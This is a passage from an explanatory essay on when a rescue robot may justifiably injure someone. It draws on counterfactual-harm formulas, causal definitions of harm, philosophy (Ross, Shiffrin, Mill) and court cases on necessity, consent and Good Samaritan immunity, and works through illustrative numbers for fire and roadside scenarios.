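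Progress since then has been slower than those demonstrations suggested. In February 2025 Reuters reported that AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid from Waseda University in Tokyo, had rolled a man onto his side, as a carer would to change a nappy or prevent bedsores. The man was lying on a bed, and the task was not urgent. AIREC was still a prototype, and project leader Shigeki Sugano expected such robots to be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030.

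Armies have a more urgent need, because drones make it dangerous to send stretcher-bearers to the wounded. In the 2000s the American company Vecna developed BEAR, a remote-controlled tracked robot with hydraulic arms that was meant to pick up a wounded soldier and carry him to safety, but it remained a prototype. The ground vehicles that Ukraine now uses are much simpler, essentially remote-controlled stretchers. In November 2025 a Ukrainian medical battalion reported that one of them, MAUL, had brought back a soldier who had spent 33 days wounded behind Russian lines. MAUL carries the casualty in an armoured capsule but has no arms to lift him in.

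People decide whether a rescue with these vehicles is worth the pain and the risk. Commanders and medics choose whether to send one, and an operator drives it. The wounded soldier climbs aboard, or comrades load him and choose where to hold him. The vehicle can't bring back a soldier who is alone and unconscious, even if it reaches him.

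## Comparing the rescue with what would otherwise have happened

A force limit applies to dragging a person in the same way whether or not the building is on fire. To take the fire into account, a robot has to compare what dragging would do to the person with what would happen to them otherwise.

Patrick Lin relied on this comparison in the survey that Stanford CIS reprinted. He accepted that any harm a robot causes technically breaks the First Law, but he thought the more important meaning of "harm" was sometimes net harm. Drilling a child's cavity hurts her, and making her take awful medicine may too, but the adults are trying to save her from a greater harm. The same reasoning covers the fire case. Lin expected this to be hard to program because the robot might have to consider a huge range of future effects to work out the net result.

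### The counterfactual comparative account

Philosophers have a more exact version of net harm, called the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an act harms a person if, on balance, she would have been better off had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. It is called "counterfactual" because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

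On this account, dragging someone out of a fire that would have killed them doesn't harm them, however much it hurts. Breaking a trapped arm to free them doesn't harm them either, if living with the injury is better for them than dying. In the roadside case, the ambulance would have arrived anyway, so dragging the person out of the car causes pain and perhaps paralysis without any benefit. The account distinguishes the spine case from the roadside case, which a definition of injury as bodily damage could not do.

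A robot can't apply the account as it stands. It has to act before it knows how either course of events would turn out, so it needs to estimate the harm in advance. Its designer also has to decide what "had not performed it" means, because the robot's alternative to dragging the person might be standing still or fetching a blanket.

### A formula for expected harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned the account into a formula. Its first example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A riskier drug cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both drugs leave 80 per cent of patients alive, so a system that compares only survival rates can't distinguish them. But the riskier drug, unlike the first, kills some patients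 who would have recovered without treatment. They are half of those it kills, or 10 per cent of all who take it.

To capture this difference, Richens and colleagues compare each action with a default, which in this example is no treatment. Let U be the value of the outcome to the person. Then:

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U(action) − U(default))]

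E is the average over all possible situations, weighted by probability. In each situation, the formula compares how the same person would fare under the action and under the default. A shortfall under the action counts as harm, and a gain counts as benefit. "Max" replaces any negative difference with zero, so harm and benefit are totaled separately.

Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected value from choosing the action over the default. An agent that maximises expected value is therefore indifferent to adding a unit of harm if it also adds a unit of benefit. Many people would want a doctor, or a robot, to be more reluctant than that. So Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty and have the agent maximise the average of

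V = U − λh

where h is the harm and λ (lambda) is the harm aversion. At λ = 0, the agent ignores the distinction between harm and benefit. At λ = 10, it accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 11 extra units of benefit.

### The fire case in numbers

The values and probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that no harm beyond the broken leg is worth 1, pain alone 0.95, paralysis 0.4 and death 0. If the robot leaves the person in the burning building, they die with probability 0.9 and escape further harm with probability 0.1, perhaps because firefighters arrive. If it drags them out, they suffer pain alone with probability 0.97 and paralysis with probability 0.03. The fire case strictly involves no lasting damage, but this example includes a small risk of paralysis to make it closer to a real rescue.

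Dragging has an expected value of 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.4, or 0.9335, and leaving has an expected value of 0.1. The drag can harm the person only if they would otherwise have survived unhurt, which is one case in ten. In those cases, the drag lowers the value of their outcome by 0.05 if it causes only pain and by 0.6 if it paralyses them, an average of 0.0665. The expected harm is a tenth of that, 0.00665. In the other nine cases, the person would have died, so the full value of the drag counts as benefit, and the expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.9335, or 0.84015.

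When leaving is the default, the robot drags the person out as long as 0.9335 − 0.00665λ is greater than 0.1. This holds until λ reaches about 125, so even a robot very averse to harm carries out the rescue.

In the roadside case, suppose that leaving the person gives a value of 1 for certain, because the ambulance is coming. Dragging the person then has an expected harm of 0.0665 and no benefit, so it is the worse choice at any λ of zero or more. A greater risk of paralysis would make it worse still.

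The table adds two harder cases. In the spine case, the risk of paralysis is 26 per cent, the share of patients who deteriorated in Toscano's study. In the trapped-limb case, the person is certain to lose a limb and is left with a value of 0.6.

| Case | Value of leaving | Value of rescue | Expected harm | Expected benefit | Robot rescues if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.1 | 0.9335 | 0.00665 | 0.84015 | 125 |
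| Spine | 0.1 | 0.807 | 0.0193 | 0.7263 | 37 |
| Trapped limb | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 12.5 |
| Roadside | 1 | 0.9335 | 0.0665 | 0 | never rescues |

The level of harm aversion, λ, therefore matters most in the cases where the rescue does real damage. Richens and colleagues tried values of 0, 10 and 100 on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, and they think a relatively large λ suits medicine. Raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose only from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. They also found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the effect. A robot deciding whether to rescue someone from a fire has no similar intermediate option. At λ = 100, it would still drag out the person in the fire case, but would leave the people in the spine and trapped-limb cases to burn.

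The refusal case doesn't fit this arithmetic well. Richens and colleagues allow the value of an outcome to depend on the action that led to it, so a designer could subtract value when the robot moves a person against their will. In the fire example, even with λ at zero, the deduction would have to exceed 0.8335 before the robot obeyed the refusal. A deduction that large values being left alone nearly as much as a life. If the person has a right to refuse, a designer would do better to program that right as a veto.

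### Why a count of injuries is not enough

Penalising the robot whenever someone it has moved turns out to be injured avoids counterfactuals, but it can lead to needless harm. Harm is needless when another action would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. Richens and colleagues prove that there is always some change in conditions under which maximising an objective that depends only on what actually happens leads to needless harm, provided that outcomes matter to the person and the robot has at least two options besides the default. Retraining the robot with the same objective under the new conditions doesn't remove the problem.

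Suppose two ways of carrying people out of buildings have the same survival rate, but one sometimes kills people who would have escaped by themselves. A designer can penalize that method. But the harm the method does depends on how many people would have escaped unaided, which may differ between a block of flats and a care home. A penalty that worked in the flats may be wrong in the care home, even if the robot has accurate records of every rescue in both.

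Risk aversion cannot replace harm aversion. A risk-averse agent tends to avoid actions whose outcomes vary. If a person is certain to die when left, leaving them has only one outcome, so a sufficiently risk-averse robot will do that rather than attempt a drag that nearly always succeeds but occasionally paralyses someone. A harm-averse robot with leaving as its default will drag the person out at any λ, because under these values no result of the drag is worse than death. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a risk-averse assistant shrinks or cancels a client's investment rather than make a trade that is sure to add 10 dollars to her return.

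The formula for harm requires information that no experiment can supply directly, because nobody can observe the same person both being dragged out and being left. The example assumed that the two outcomes are independent. Without that assumption, the same probabilities allow a range of values for the expected harm, from 0.005 if the drag paralyses only people who would have died in the fire to 0.0215 if it paralyses only people who would have survived. The level of harm aversion needed to stop the rescue could therefore be anywhere between about 39 and 167.

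Anyone inspecting the robot faces a similar limit. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer who sees only a system's behaviour can put bounds on the harm the system predicts it will cause, but usually can't work out the exact figure. For that, an inspector would need access to the model the robot uses to predict outcomes.

### Choosing the default

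In the calculations so far, the default was to leave the person. The harm of an action is how far its outcome falls short of the default outcome, so leaving could never count as a harm. If the designer makes dragging the default, leaving someone in the fire has an expected harm of 0.84015 and an expected benefit of 0.00665. These were the expected benefit and expected harm of dragging when leaving was the default.

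Philosophers discuss this choice using an example about golf clubs. Alice decides not to give Bob her clubs, although he would have enjoyed them. If the default is that she gives them to him, she has harmed him, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues make keeping them the default, so Alice merely fails to benefit Bob. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default should be that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. The appropriate default depends on what Alice owes Bob. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever uses the formula and give no general method for making it.

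For a robot, the choice amounts to deciding whether it has a duty to rescue. Asimov's inaction clause gives it that duty, which suggests dragging the person out as the default in a fire. A rule with only the injury clause suggests leaving the person there as the default.

The default also determines whether harm aversion makes the robot more or less likely to attempt a rescue. Suppose a person left in place either dies or comes out unhurt, and dragging them has the same results as in the fire example. The next table gives the chance of death above which the robot drags them.

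| Harm aversion (λ) | Default is to leave | Default is to drag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 88% | 0.07% |

With no harm aversion, the default makes no difference. At λ = 10, a robot that leaves people by default waits until the chance of death is almost 50%, while one that drags them by default pulls people out of places that are almost certainly safe. The second robot would behave much like those in "Little Lost Robot". Raising λ to make the robot safer may therefore cause more unnecessary drags or more deaths, depending on the default. Setting λ near zero avoids both effects, but the robot then gives no special weight to harm that it causes.

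Another drawback of making the drag the default is that the robot's standard drag is then compared with itself, so it never counts as harmful, even when it paralyses someone. A manufacturer that used this default to count the harm its robots did would leave out every injury from a standard rescue.

### The careless rescuer

Suppose a robot drags someone out of a fire so roughly that it breaks their neck and kills them, but they would certainly have burned to death if left there. Compared with being left, the person is no worse off, so on the counterfactual account the robot did not harm them. But most people would say that the robot killed them. Philosophers call this the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another cause that would have produced the same result.

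A robot that maximises V will prefer a careful drag to a rough one, because the careful drag has a much higher expected value. But the harm penalty adds nothing to that preference, because no drag counts as harm when the alternative is certain death. If the rule were only to cause no net harm, the careful and the careless robot would both comply.

One remedy is to use the careful drag as the default when judging the careless one. The harm is then 0.95, the difference between pain only and death. Richens and colleagues also offer a more general remedy, which is to count only some of the ways an action affects a person. The drag injures the person directly and takes them away from the fire. If the calculation leaves out the escape from the fire, it compares the broken neck with being unhurt, and the robot has done harm.

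However, leaving out the fire makes every painful rescue count as harmful too, because the calculation ignores the death that the robot prevented. Richens and colleagues accept that direct harm and total harm can differ. They compare a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, and so stops another thief from stealing two, with a woman who shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. The two stories have the same causal structure, yet people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and the woman did not. Richens and colleagues count direct harm for the thief and total harm for the woman, based on what people mean in each story when they ask whether Bob was harmed. A robot would need someone to make that choice for it.

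### Harm and strict harm

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with pre-emption by making causation part of the definition. Their default is a level of well-being rather than an action. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: the person ends up below the default level.
- H2: there is an alternative such that taking the action rather than the alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

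It strictly harms the person if it also meets a third condition for that alternative:

- H3: the alternative would have left the person at least as well off.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, taken from Halpern's earlier work. To test whether an action caused an outcome, one imagines the alternative action and may hold some other facts fixed as they actually turned out. This is why H2 and H3 can give different answers.

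The main example is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take control, but the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Being unhurt is worth 1 to Bob, the injury from the fence leaves him at 0.5, and hitting the stationary car would have left him at 0. If the default is being unhurt, H1 holds. H2 also holds, because if the car had not steered into the fence, and we hold fixed the fact that it never hit the stationary car, Bob would have been unhurt. Steering into the fence therefore caused his injury, and the car harmed him. H3 fails, because doing nothing would really have led to the worse crash. The car therefore did not strictly harm Bob, and its manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

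Dragging someone out of a fire has the same structure, provided that the model has a separate variable for whether the person burns. The pain puts them at 0.95, below a default of 1. They did not in fact burn. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the drag, they come out unhurt, so the drag caused their pain. The drag is therefore harm, but it is not strict harm, because leaving them would actually have killed them.

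Suppose the robot could have used a stretcher within reach to get the person out in time and without pain. Dragging the person then left them worse off than the stretcher would have, so it meets H3 and counts as strict harm. This holds only if the stretcher was a real option in that room at that moment. Bob makes a similar complaint about the car, because he believes he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. Beckers and colleagues claim only to show exactly what the two sides disagree about, not to settle the dispute.

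The definition also covers the careless rescuer, a robot that broke the person's neck before the fire could kill them. If one holds fixed the fact that the person didn't burn, they would have lived without the robot's action, so the robot caused their death. Leaving them would have been no better, but H3 requires only that the alternative be at least as good, so the killing is strict harm. It is also strict harm when compared with dragging the person out carefully.

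However, a decision can count as harm under this definition even when it seems to have caused none. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But the definition holds fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire. On that assumption the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm. A robot could face the same situation in front of a burning room whose floor would collapse under its weight. If it stays out and the person inside burns, the definition holds fixed the fact that the floor stayed up, so the robot counts as having harmed them.

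The result can also depend on how someone models the events. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case in which Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. Veronica does not count as harming Betty if the model's only options are this rescue and letting her drown, with no separate variable for drowning. If the model also includes a rescue that doesn't break Betty's arm, the answer depends on the default outcome used for comparison. Veronica harmed Betty if the default is escaping unhurt, but not if it is drowning. Beckers and colleagues think the lower default is defensible, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to Betty.

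Their companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), gives a formula for the amount of harm and suggests that people may use a lower default in a bad situation than in a good one. As Richens and colleagues restate the formula, the amount is how far the person's outcome falls below the default or the best alternative outcome, whichever is lower. Dragging someone painfully when a stretcher was available therefore does 0.05 of harm, however bad the fire was.

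These definitions suit an investigation after a rescue better than a decision during one. To decide whether an action caused harm, a program must search through alternatives and combinations of facts to hold fixed, and the search quickly grows too large. Beckers and colleagues expect practical models to have only a few variables. That seems reasonable for an accident report, but a robot chooses among a continuous range of grips, speeds and routes. It would have to reduce these to a short list before applying H1 to H3.

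### More than two options

Comparing options two at a time may also cause problems for a robot that can drag, carry or wait. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) construct an example with three choices for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active.

Without treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest still have the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure one patient in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form. Sawant and Stensrud rank the outcomes from worst to best: death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

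They then compare the options by the share of patients who would do better on each. Strong antibiotics beat no treatment for between half and two-thirds of patients, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones for between half and two-thirds. But no treatment beats weak antibiotics for between two-thirds and five-sixths. Someone who always switches to an option that benefits at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment.

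This happens because the method counts how many people do better or worse and ignores by how much. If the outcomes are scored from 1 to 6, all three options have the same average, 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that decisions should rest on expected utility instead, which always puts the options in a consistent order once someone has fixed the values. That order depends heavily on the values chosen. In their own tables, one reasonable-looking set ranks strong antibiotics first and another ranks them last.

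Their argument counts against a robot that minimises the probability of harm. In the fire example, dragging has a 10 per cent chance of leaving the person worse off, usually only by the pain of the drag. A rule that allowed at most a 5 per cent chance of harm would forbid the rescue. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the "harm rate", the share of people who end up worse off, from the "harm value", the expected loss. The drag has a harm rate of 10 per cent and a harm value of 0.00665.

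The result does not affect the formula U − λh with a fixed default, because the formula gives each option a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. A robot that replans every second and takes its current plan as the new default also can't cycle between plans, as long as λ is not negative. It changes plan only if the expected gain exceeds the harm penalty, so each change raises the expected value. But it may keep a poor plan because every improvement carries some risk of harm.

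Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) give a more general defence in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. They show that preferences of this kind satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if each option's description includes both what happened and what would have happened under the alternatives. If the descriptions include only actual outcomes, the preferences can depend on which options were available. This dependence matches the stretcher example, in which the same painful drag is harder to defend when the robot could have chosen a painless method, although it may look irrational.

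### Shiffrin's objection

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that a rescue can harm someone even if it leaves them better off. In a 1999 article on lawsuits brought by people who claim that being born harmed them, she says that a rescuer who breaks someone's arm while saving them harms them but has a justification. *Wrongful life lawsuits*, Pomona College course notes that draw on her article, gives an example much like Calo's, of someone breaking your arm while pulling you out of a burning car.

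Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, held instead that the broken arm was not genuinely harmful because the benefit of the rescue outweighed it, according to the summary on MIT OpenCourseWare. Feinberg and Shiffrin agree that the rescuer should act, but disagree over whether the rescue is an exception to a rule against harm or falls outside the rule.

Ordinary speech supports Shiffrin's view. We would say that a person with a broken arm has something wrong with them, even if they escaped a fire. Elizabeth Harman, another philosopher, defends a definition on which causing someone pain, disability or death is enough to harm them, whatever the alternative was. Richens and colleagues object that such definitions miss some harms. If a thief steals half of a lottery win, the victim is still rich and so not in a bad condition, but the theft harmed them. This is a good reason not to use Harman's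 list as a complete account of harm, but it matters less for a robot's rule against injury, because a designer can write a separate rule against theft.

Shiffrin describes a rich man who gives gold to the people of an island by dropping bars from the air, because he can't reach them any other way. One bar breaks an islander's arm but makes him wealthy, and he may well be glad on balance that it happened. Shiffrin thinks it was wrong to impose the injury without his consent, although breaking his arm to save his life would have been permissible. Comparing outcomes can't explain the difference, because the islander comes out ahead in both cases. A robot that judged injuries by net harm alone could injure people whenever it calculated that they would gain enough, even if they were in no danger.

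If injuring someone to prevent a greater harm is different from injuring them to provide a benefit, a designer needs to know which a rescue does. Dragging someone out of a fire prevents a harm, and so does cutting off a trapped limb. The formula U − λh does not distinguish preventing harm from providing a benefit, because it counts a life saved and a fortune gained as the same kind of benefit, differing only in size. A designer who accepts Shiffrin's view could still use the formula to choose the least damaging way to get someone out, but would need a separate condition that allows the robot to injure a person only to prevent a greater harm to that person.

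## Justifying a breach by emergency or consent

Letting a robot injure someone only to prevent a greater harm to that person requires an exception to its rule, not a new definition of injury. A robot that drags someone out of a fire still hurts them, just as Shiffrin's rescuer still harms the person whose arm he breaks, but the robot has a justification. Courts have long reasoned this way about people who handle others without permission, and Calo took the idea from them.

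### Breaking a rule on its face

In the answer that Stanford CIS reprinted, Calo distinguishes a "prima facie" violation, which breaks a rule on its face, from one that "ultimately requires a remedy". His example is a boxing match. He defines battery as unwanted physical touching that is harmful or offensive. A punch hurts and neither boxer wants to be hit, so every punch looks like battery. But no court would find battery, because each boxer consented by stepping into the ring.

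Calo applies his distinction to a robot that inflicts pain at someone's request and for their pleasure. In his burning building example, an unconscious person on the floor has not requested anything. If the robot may drag them out, the justification is the emergency, or a guess about what they would say if they could. Calo's distinction therefore has to cover both consent and emergency, which conflict when the person in the fire refuses to be moved.

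The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the best-known account of prima facie duties in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He lists several, including keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them. Each is a real reason for or against an act. When they conflict, a person's actual duty is the one that is weightier in the circumstances. For instance, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise to help the victims of an accident.

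Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", which suggests a duty that vanishes on closer inspection. He thought an outweighed duty remains real. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend to meet a weightier duty has nothing to be ashamed of, but still has a duty to make it up to the friend somehow.

Whether an emergency cancels the rule against hurting people affects how a robot carries out a rescue. If it did, the robot would have no reason to drag someone gently. If the rule still counts, every avoidable jolt is a further breach, and the robot also has a reason to get the person treated afterwards.

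The law can require a remedy even for a justified act, which complicates Calo's distinction. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that a crew had acted prudently in keeping their ship tied to a dock during a storm, but made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock. The owner had saved its ship at someone else's expense. A person dragged from a fire has a weaker claim to compensation, because the rescue was for their own benefit.

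Ross thought the duty not to injure was generally stricter than the duty to help, but he gave no formula for weighing them and left particular conflicts to judgement. A programmer needs something more definite, and judges have come closer to providing it because they have had to state when one person may handle another without consent.

### Battery and necessity

In *F v West Berkshire Health Authority* (1989), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered whether doctors could lawfully sterilise a 36-year-old woman who lacked the mental capacity to consent. Lord Goff, one of the judges, started from the principle that every person's body is inviolate. Touching someone without a lawful excuse can be battery, even if it does no damage and the motive is kind. A surgeon who operates in the mistaken belief that the patient has consented may commit battery.

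Everyday life would be impossible without some exceptions. Judges had explained that jostling in a crowded street was lawful because people who go out give implied consent to a few bumps. Lord Goff found this artificial, since young children and people with severe mental disorders also go out and may be unable to consent. He preferred a general exception for the ordinary contact of daily life. Medical treatment falls outside that exception, and hauling someone across a floor presumably does too.

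Lord Goff relied on necessity to justify treatment without consent. The common law already allowed people to damage property in a crisis, for example by destroying a house to stop the Great Fire of London from spreading. He identified another group of cases, in which someone helps a person without their consent. In his simplest example, which is close to Calo's, a man who forcibly drags another out of the path of an oncoming vehicle "commits no wrong".

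Necessity requires that it be impracticable to communicate with the person and that the helper do what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. Lord Goff ruled out "officious" intervention, which includes stepping in when a more appropriate helper is available and willing, or acting against the person's known wishes, so far as the person can form them rationally. The Clough poem that provoked Asimov into writing the inaction clause also uses the word "officiously". The clause has none of Lord Goff's limits, so it would require some rescues that his principle does not justify.

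Lord Goff imagined a railway accident in which a surgeon amputates an unconscious passenger's limb to free him from the wreckage, and thought that necessity could make this lawful. A robot without surgical skill would have more difficulty meeting the standard of a reasonable person, especially if a surgeon was on the way. Lord Goff added that a surgeon treating a temporarily unconscious patient should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient wakes up and can decide.

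American courts usually reach similar results by presuming consent. In *Shine v. Vega* (1999), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts quoted an influential federal decision, *Canterbury v. Spence*, on when this emergency exception applies. The patient must be unable to consent, and the harm from not treating them must be imminent and greater than the harm the treatment might cause. A robot that presumes consent has to estimate what this particular person would say, whereas one that relies on necessity has to judge what is best for them. The two answers are almost always the same for a stranger in a burning room.

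The Massachusetts court also put the burden of proof on the doctor and hospital that relied on the exception. It reasoned in part, again following *Canterbury*, that whoever claims an exception is more likely to have the facts. The maker of a robot with cameras, microphones and force sensors is even more likely to have them, and could reasonably be required to produce a recording of the smoke, the grip and anything the person said.

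### Van Horn v. Watson

On Halloween night in 2004, Alexandra Van Horn left a Los Angeles bar in a car that crashed into a kerb and a light pole at about 45 miles per hour. Her friend Lisa Torti, who was in another car, stopped to help and took her out of the wreck. Van Horn was permanently paralysed. She sued Torti, alleging that the crash had injured only her vertebrae and that Torti had damaged her spinal cord by dragging her out.

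Witnesses disagreed about whether the car looked dangerous and how Torti moved Van Horn. Torti testified that she saw smoke and liquid coming from the car, feared that it would catch fire or "blow up", and lifted Van Horn out with one arm under her legs and the other behind her back. Others saw no smoke and said that Torti put Van Horn down right beside the car, where she would have been in danger if it had exploded. Van Horn testified that Torti grabbed her by the arm and yanked her out "like a rag doll".

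Van Horn sued for negligence, not battery. Under American common law, people generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but anyone who chooses to help must take reasonable care. So the law has something like Asimov's injury clause without the inaction clause. Torti invoked a California statute that exempted from damages anyone who, in good faith and without payment, "renders emergency care at the scene of an emergency".

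In *Van Horn v. Watson* (December 2008), the Supreme Court of California ruled by four votes to three that the statute covered only emergency medical care, which Torti did not claim to have given. The majority pointed out that the section belonged to a law on emergency medical services, which defined an emergency as a need for immediate medical attention. An early draft of a previous version of the section had also protected people who transport the injured for treatment, but the legislature had removed those words.

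Justice Baxter, writing for the other three, objected that the majority had inserted the word "medical" where the legislature had not. Under the majority's reading, he argued, a passer-by who risks her life to save someone from a burning building could be sued for an injury caused by the rescue, but not for one caused by botched resuscitation on the pavement outside.

The ruling removed Torti's immunity so that the case could go to trial, but it did not find her liable. Her lawyer told Time, in *The Perils of Being a Good Samaritan in California*, that he would argue that she had acted reasonably and would dispute whether the crash or the move caused the paralysis. The three dissenters read the statute her way, but even they agreed that she should not win without a trial, because they thought the evidence left open whether she had actually and reasonably believed there was an emergency.

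In 2009 the California Legislature, in *CA AB83*, extended the protection to nonmedical help, unless the rescuer is grossly negligent or commits wilful or wanton misconduct. The change applies only to lawsuits filed on or after its effective date, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, so it came too late for Torti. Courts in most other states had already read their own statutes broadly, according to *Larry's Legal Lessons*, a Firehouse column for firefighters.

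Good Samaritan statutes give rescuers immunity, which prevents an injured person from recovering damages even if the rescuer was somewhat careless. This differs from the justification of necessity, under which the rescuer did nothing wrong by taking hold of the person. A company that sells rescue robots would probably get no help from a law written for unpaid volunteers, so it would have to show that moving the person was reasonable and that the robot did so with reasonable care.

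Whether Torti faced the spine case or the roadside case depends on the disputed question of whether the car was smoking. If it was, she took a grave risk with Van Horn's spine to save her from a greater danger. If it was not, she should have waited for the ambulance, which arrived moments later. A fair rule has to be based on the evidence at the time of the rescue, because a car that looks ready to burn may never catch fire. A robot's recording could at least show what was visible.

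### Sorell's objection

In the Gizmodo survey, Tom Sorell doubted that a person's consent stops a robot's act from being an injury. He attributed to Thomas Hobbes the view that nothing done with a person's consent can injure them, and replied that this makes it hard to describe what is distinctive about sadomasochistic sex, where injury is part of the point. It is more natural to say that the person is injured with their consent.

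Hobbes and Sorell disagree partly because they use "injury" differently. Hobbes used it to mean a wrong, which he distinguished from damage in *Leviathan*. In his terms, someone who agrees to a beating suffers damage but no wrong. Sorell uses the word in its modern sense, so he can be right that the beating injures the person without refuting Hobbes's claim that it doesn't wrong them.

Calo could accept everything Sorell says about injury. In Calo's account, the robot does break the rule on its face, but consent justifies the breach. Asimov's text has no such exception. It treats a request to be hurt as only an order, and orders rank below the First Law. A designer who wants consent to count has to add an exception for it.

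The designer also has to decide how much injury consent can justify. In the House of Lords case, Lord Griffiths noted that boxing is legal but bare-knuckle prize fighting is not, even though both fighters agree to it. English courts had also refused to accept consent to serious injury during sadomasochistic sex, so Calo's defence of the original robot might fail in England if the robot did more than cause pain. This objection is weaker against rescue, because the injury serves a purpose that courts would accept.

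### Asking the person

A conscious person can say whether they want the robot's help, and the robot can ask as it approaches, without delaying the rescue. It should tell the person that the building is on fire, that it intends to drag them out and that this will hurt, because people can't meaningfully agree to something they haven't been told about.

CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a chapter of a law-school casebook, reprints the conditions that American tort law sets on consent. The person must have the capacity to consent, and the consent covers only the particular act or something substantially the same. It may be conditional, and it normally ends when the person withdraws it. Someone who agrees to be dragged to safety has therefore not consented to an amputation, and someone who says "yes, but not by that arm" has not consented to a robot gripping that arm.

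Behaviour can also count as consent, but it is easy to misread. The same chapter includes *O'Brien v. Cunard* (1891), in which a ship's surgeon vaccinated a passenger, Mary O'Brien, who had held up her arm. The court ruled that he could rely on what she did, whatever she privately felt. Legal scholars who later examined the trial record found that she was 17 and separated from her father, and that a steward was guarding the only way out. She may have raised her arm only because she saw no alternative.

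Someone who goes limp as a large machine approaches may be agreeing or giving up. The difference hardly matters in a fire, where the emergency can justify the rescue instead. It matters more in the roadside case, where only consent could justify moving the person, so the robot should get clear verbal consent. Even then, consent would not make it a good idea to risk paralysis for no benefit.

Withdrawal of consent is harder to interpret. Ruth Aylett and Noreen Herzfeld, who works on science and religion, both mentioned in the survey that people who practise sadomasochism agree on a safe word, because "stop" may be part of the game. A person being rescued from a fire won't have agreed on a safe word with the robot. If they scream "stop" while it drags them, they may be refusing rescue, or they may mean that the robot has caught their broken leg. The robot should ease its grip and ask which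 they mean, and if it gets no clear answer it should keep going.

If the person says nothing, the robot should treat the situation as an emergency and pull them out. The Massachusetts court would have a doctor look for a relative first if time and circumstances permit, but they seldom do in a burning room. A relative who is present can still tell the robot something useful, such as that the person is deaf.

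Waiting for permission to treat someone can be legally riskier than treating them without it. The LSU Law Center compares two hospitals faced with a child whose parents can't be reached. The first treats the child, and the parents sue over the lack of consent, but most juries would be unwilling to award damages for beneficial care given in good faith. The second is much more likely to be held liable, because it refuses to treat the child, who dies.

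### When the person refuses

Catherine Shine had lived with asthma for most of her 29 years when she went to Massachusetts General Hospital during a severe attack in March 1990. She agreed to go only if the staff gave her nothing but oxygen. A blood test showed she was very ill, and Jose Vega, the emergency physician, decided she needed a tube down her windpipe. She refused and tried to run out of the hospital with her sister, but a doctor and a security guard caught them. The staff strapped her down by all four limbs. About 45 minutes later, Vega began the procedure without having read a second blood test, which showed some improvement.

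She went home the next day. According to her family, she had nightmares and swore never to enter a hospital again. In 1992 she had another severe attack and did not want to go to hospital. Her brother called an ambulance after she lost consciousness, and she died two days later. Her father sued Vega and the hospital, claiming that the forced treatment had led to the fatal delay.

The trial judge told the jury that patients have no right to refuse treatment in a life-threatening emergency, and the jury found for the defendants. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts ordered a new trial. It held that a doctor may presume consent only if the patient is unable to give it and there is no opportunity to ask the family. An emergency, however grave, does not override a competent patient's refusal. The court did not decide whether Shine had been competent or whether Vega's actions led to her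 death. But the family's account suggests that people rescued by force may avoid rescuers later, a harm that calculations about a single rescue leave out.

Philosophers and ethicists have defended a similar freedom to take risks. An article in The Conversation, marking 75 years since "Runaround", considers a care robot whose elderly owner wants to take a steep walk. She may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant supervision. A robot that lets her go breaks the inaction clause, but the article defends it for respecting her choice. This argument covers only decisions that lead to minor injury, so it does not justify letting someone burn.

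John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) comes closer to the refusal case. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may pull him back, since he does not want to fall into the river. But if the man knows of the danger and harm is not certain, Mill thinks others should let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. This argument supports warning the person in the fire before treating their refusal as final, but it gives less support to leaving them when death is certain.

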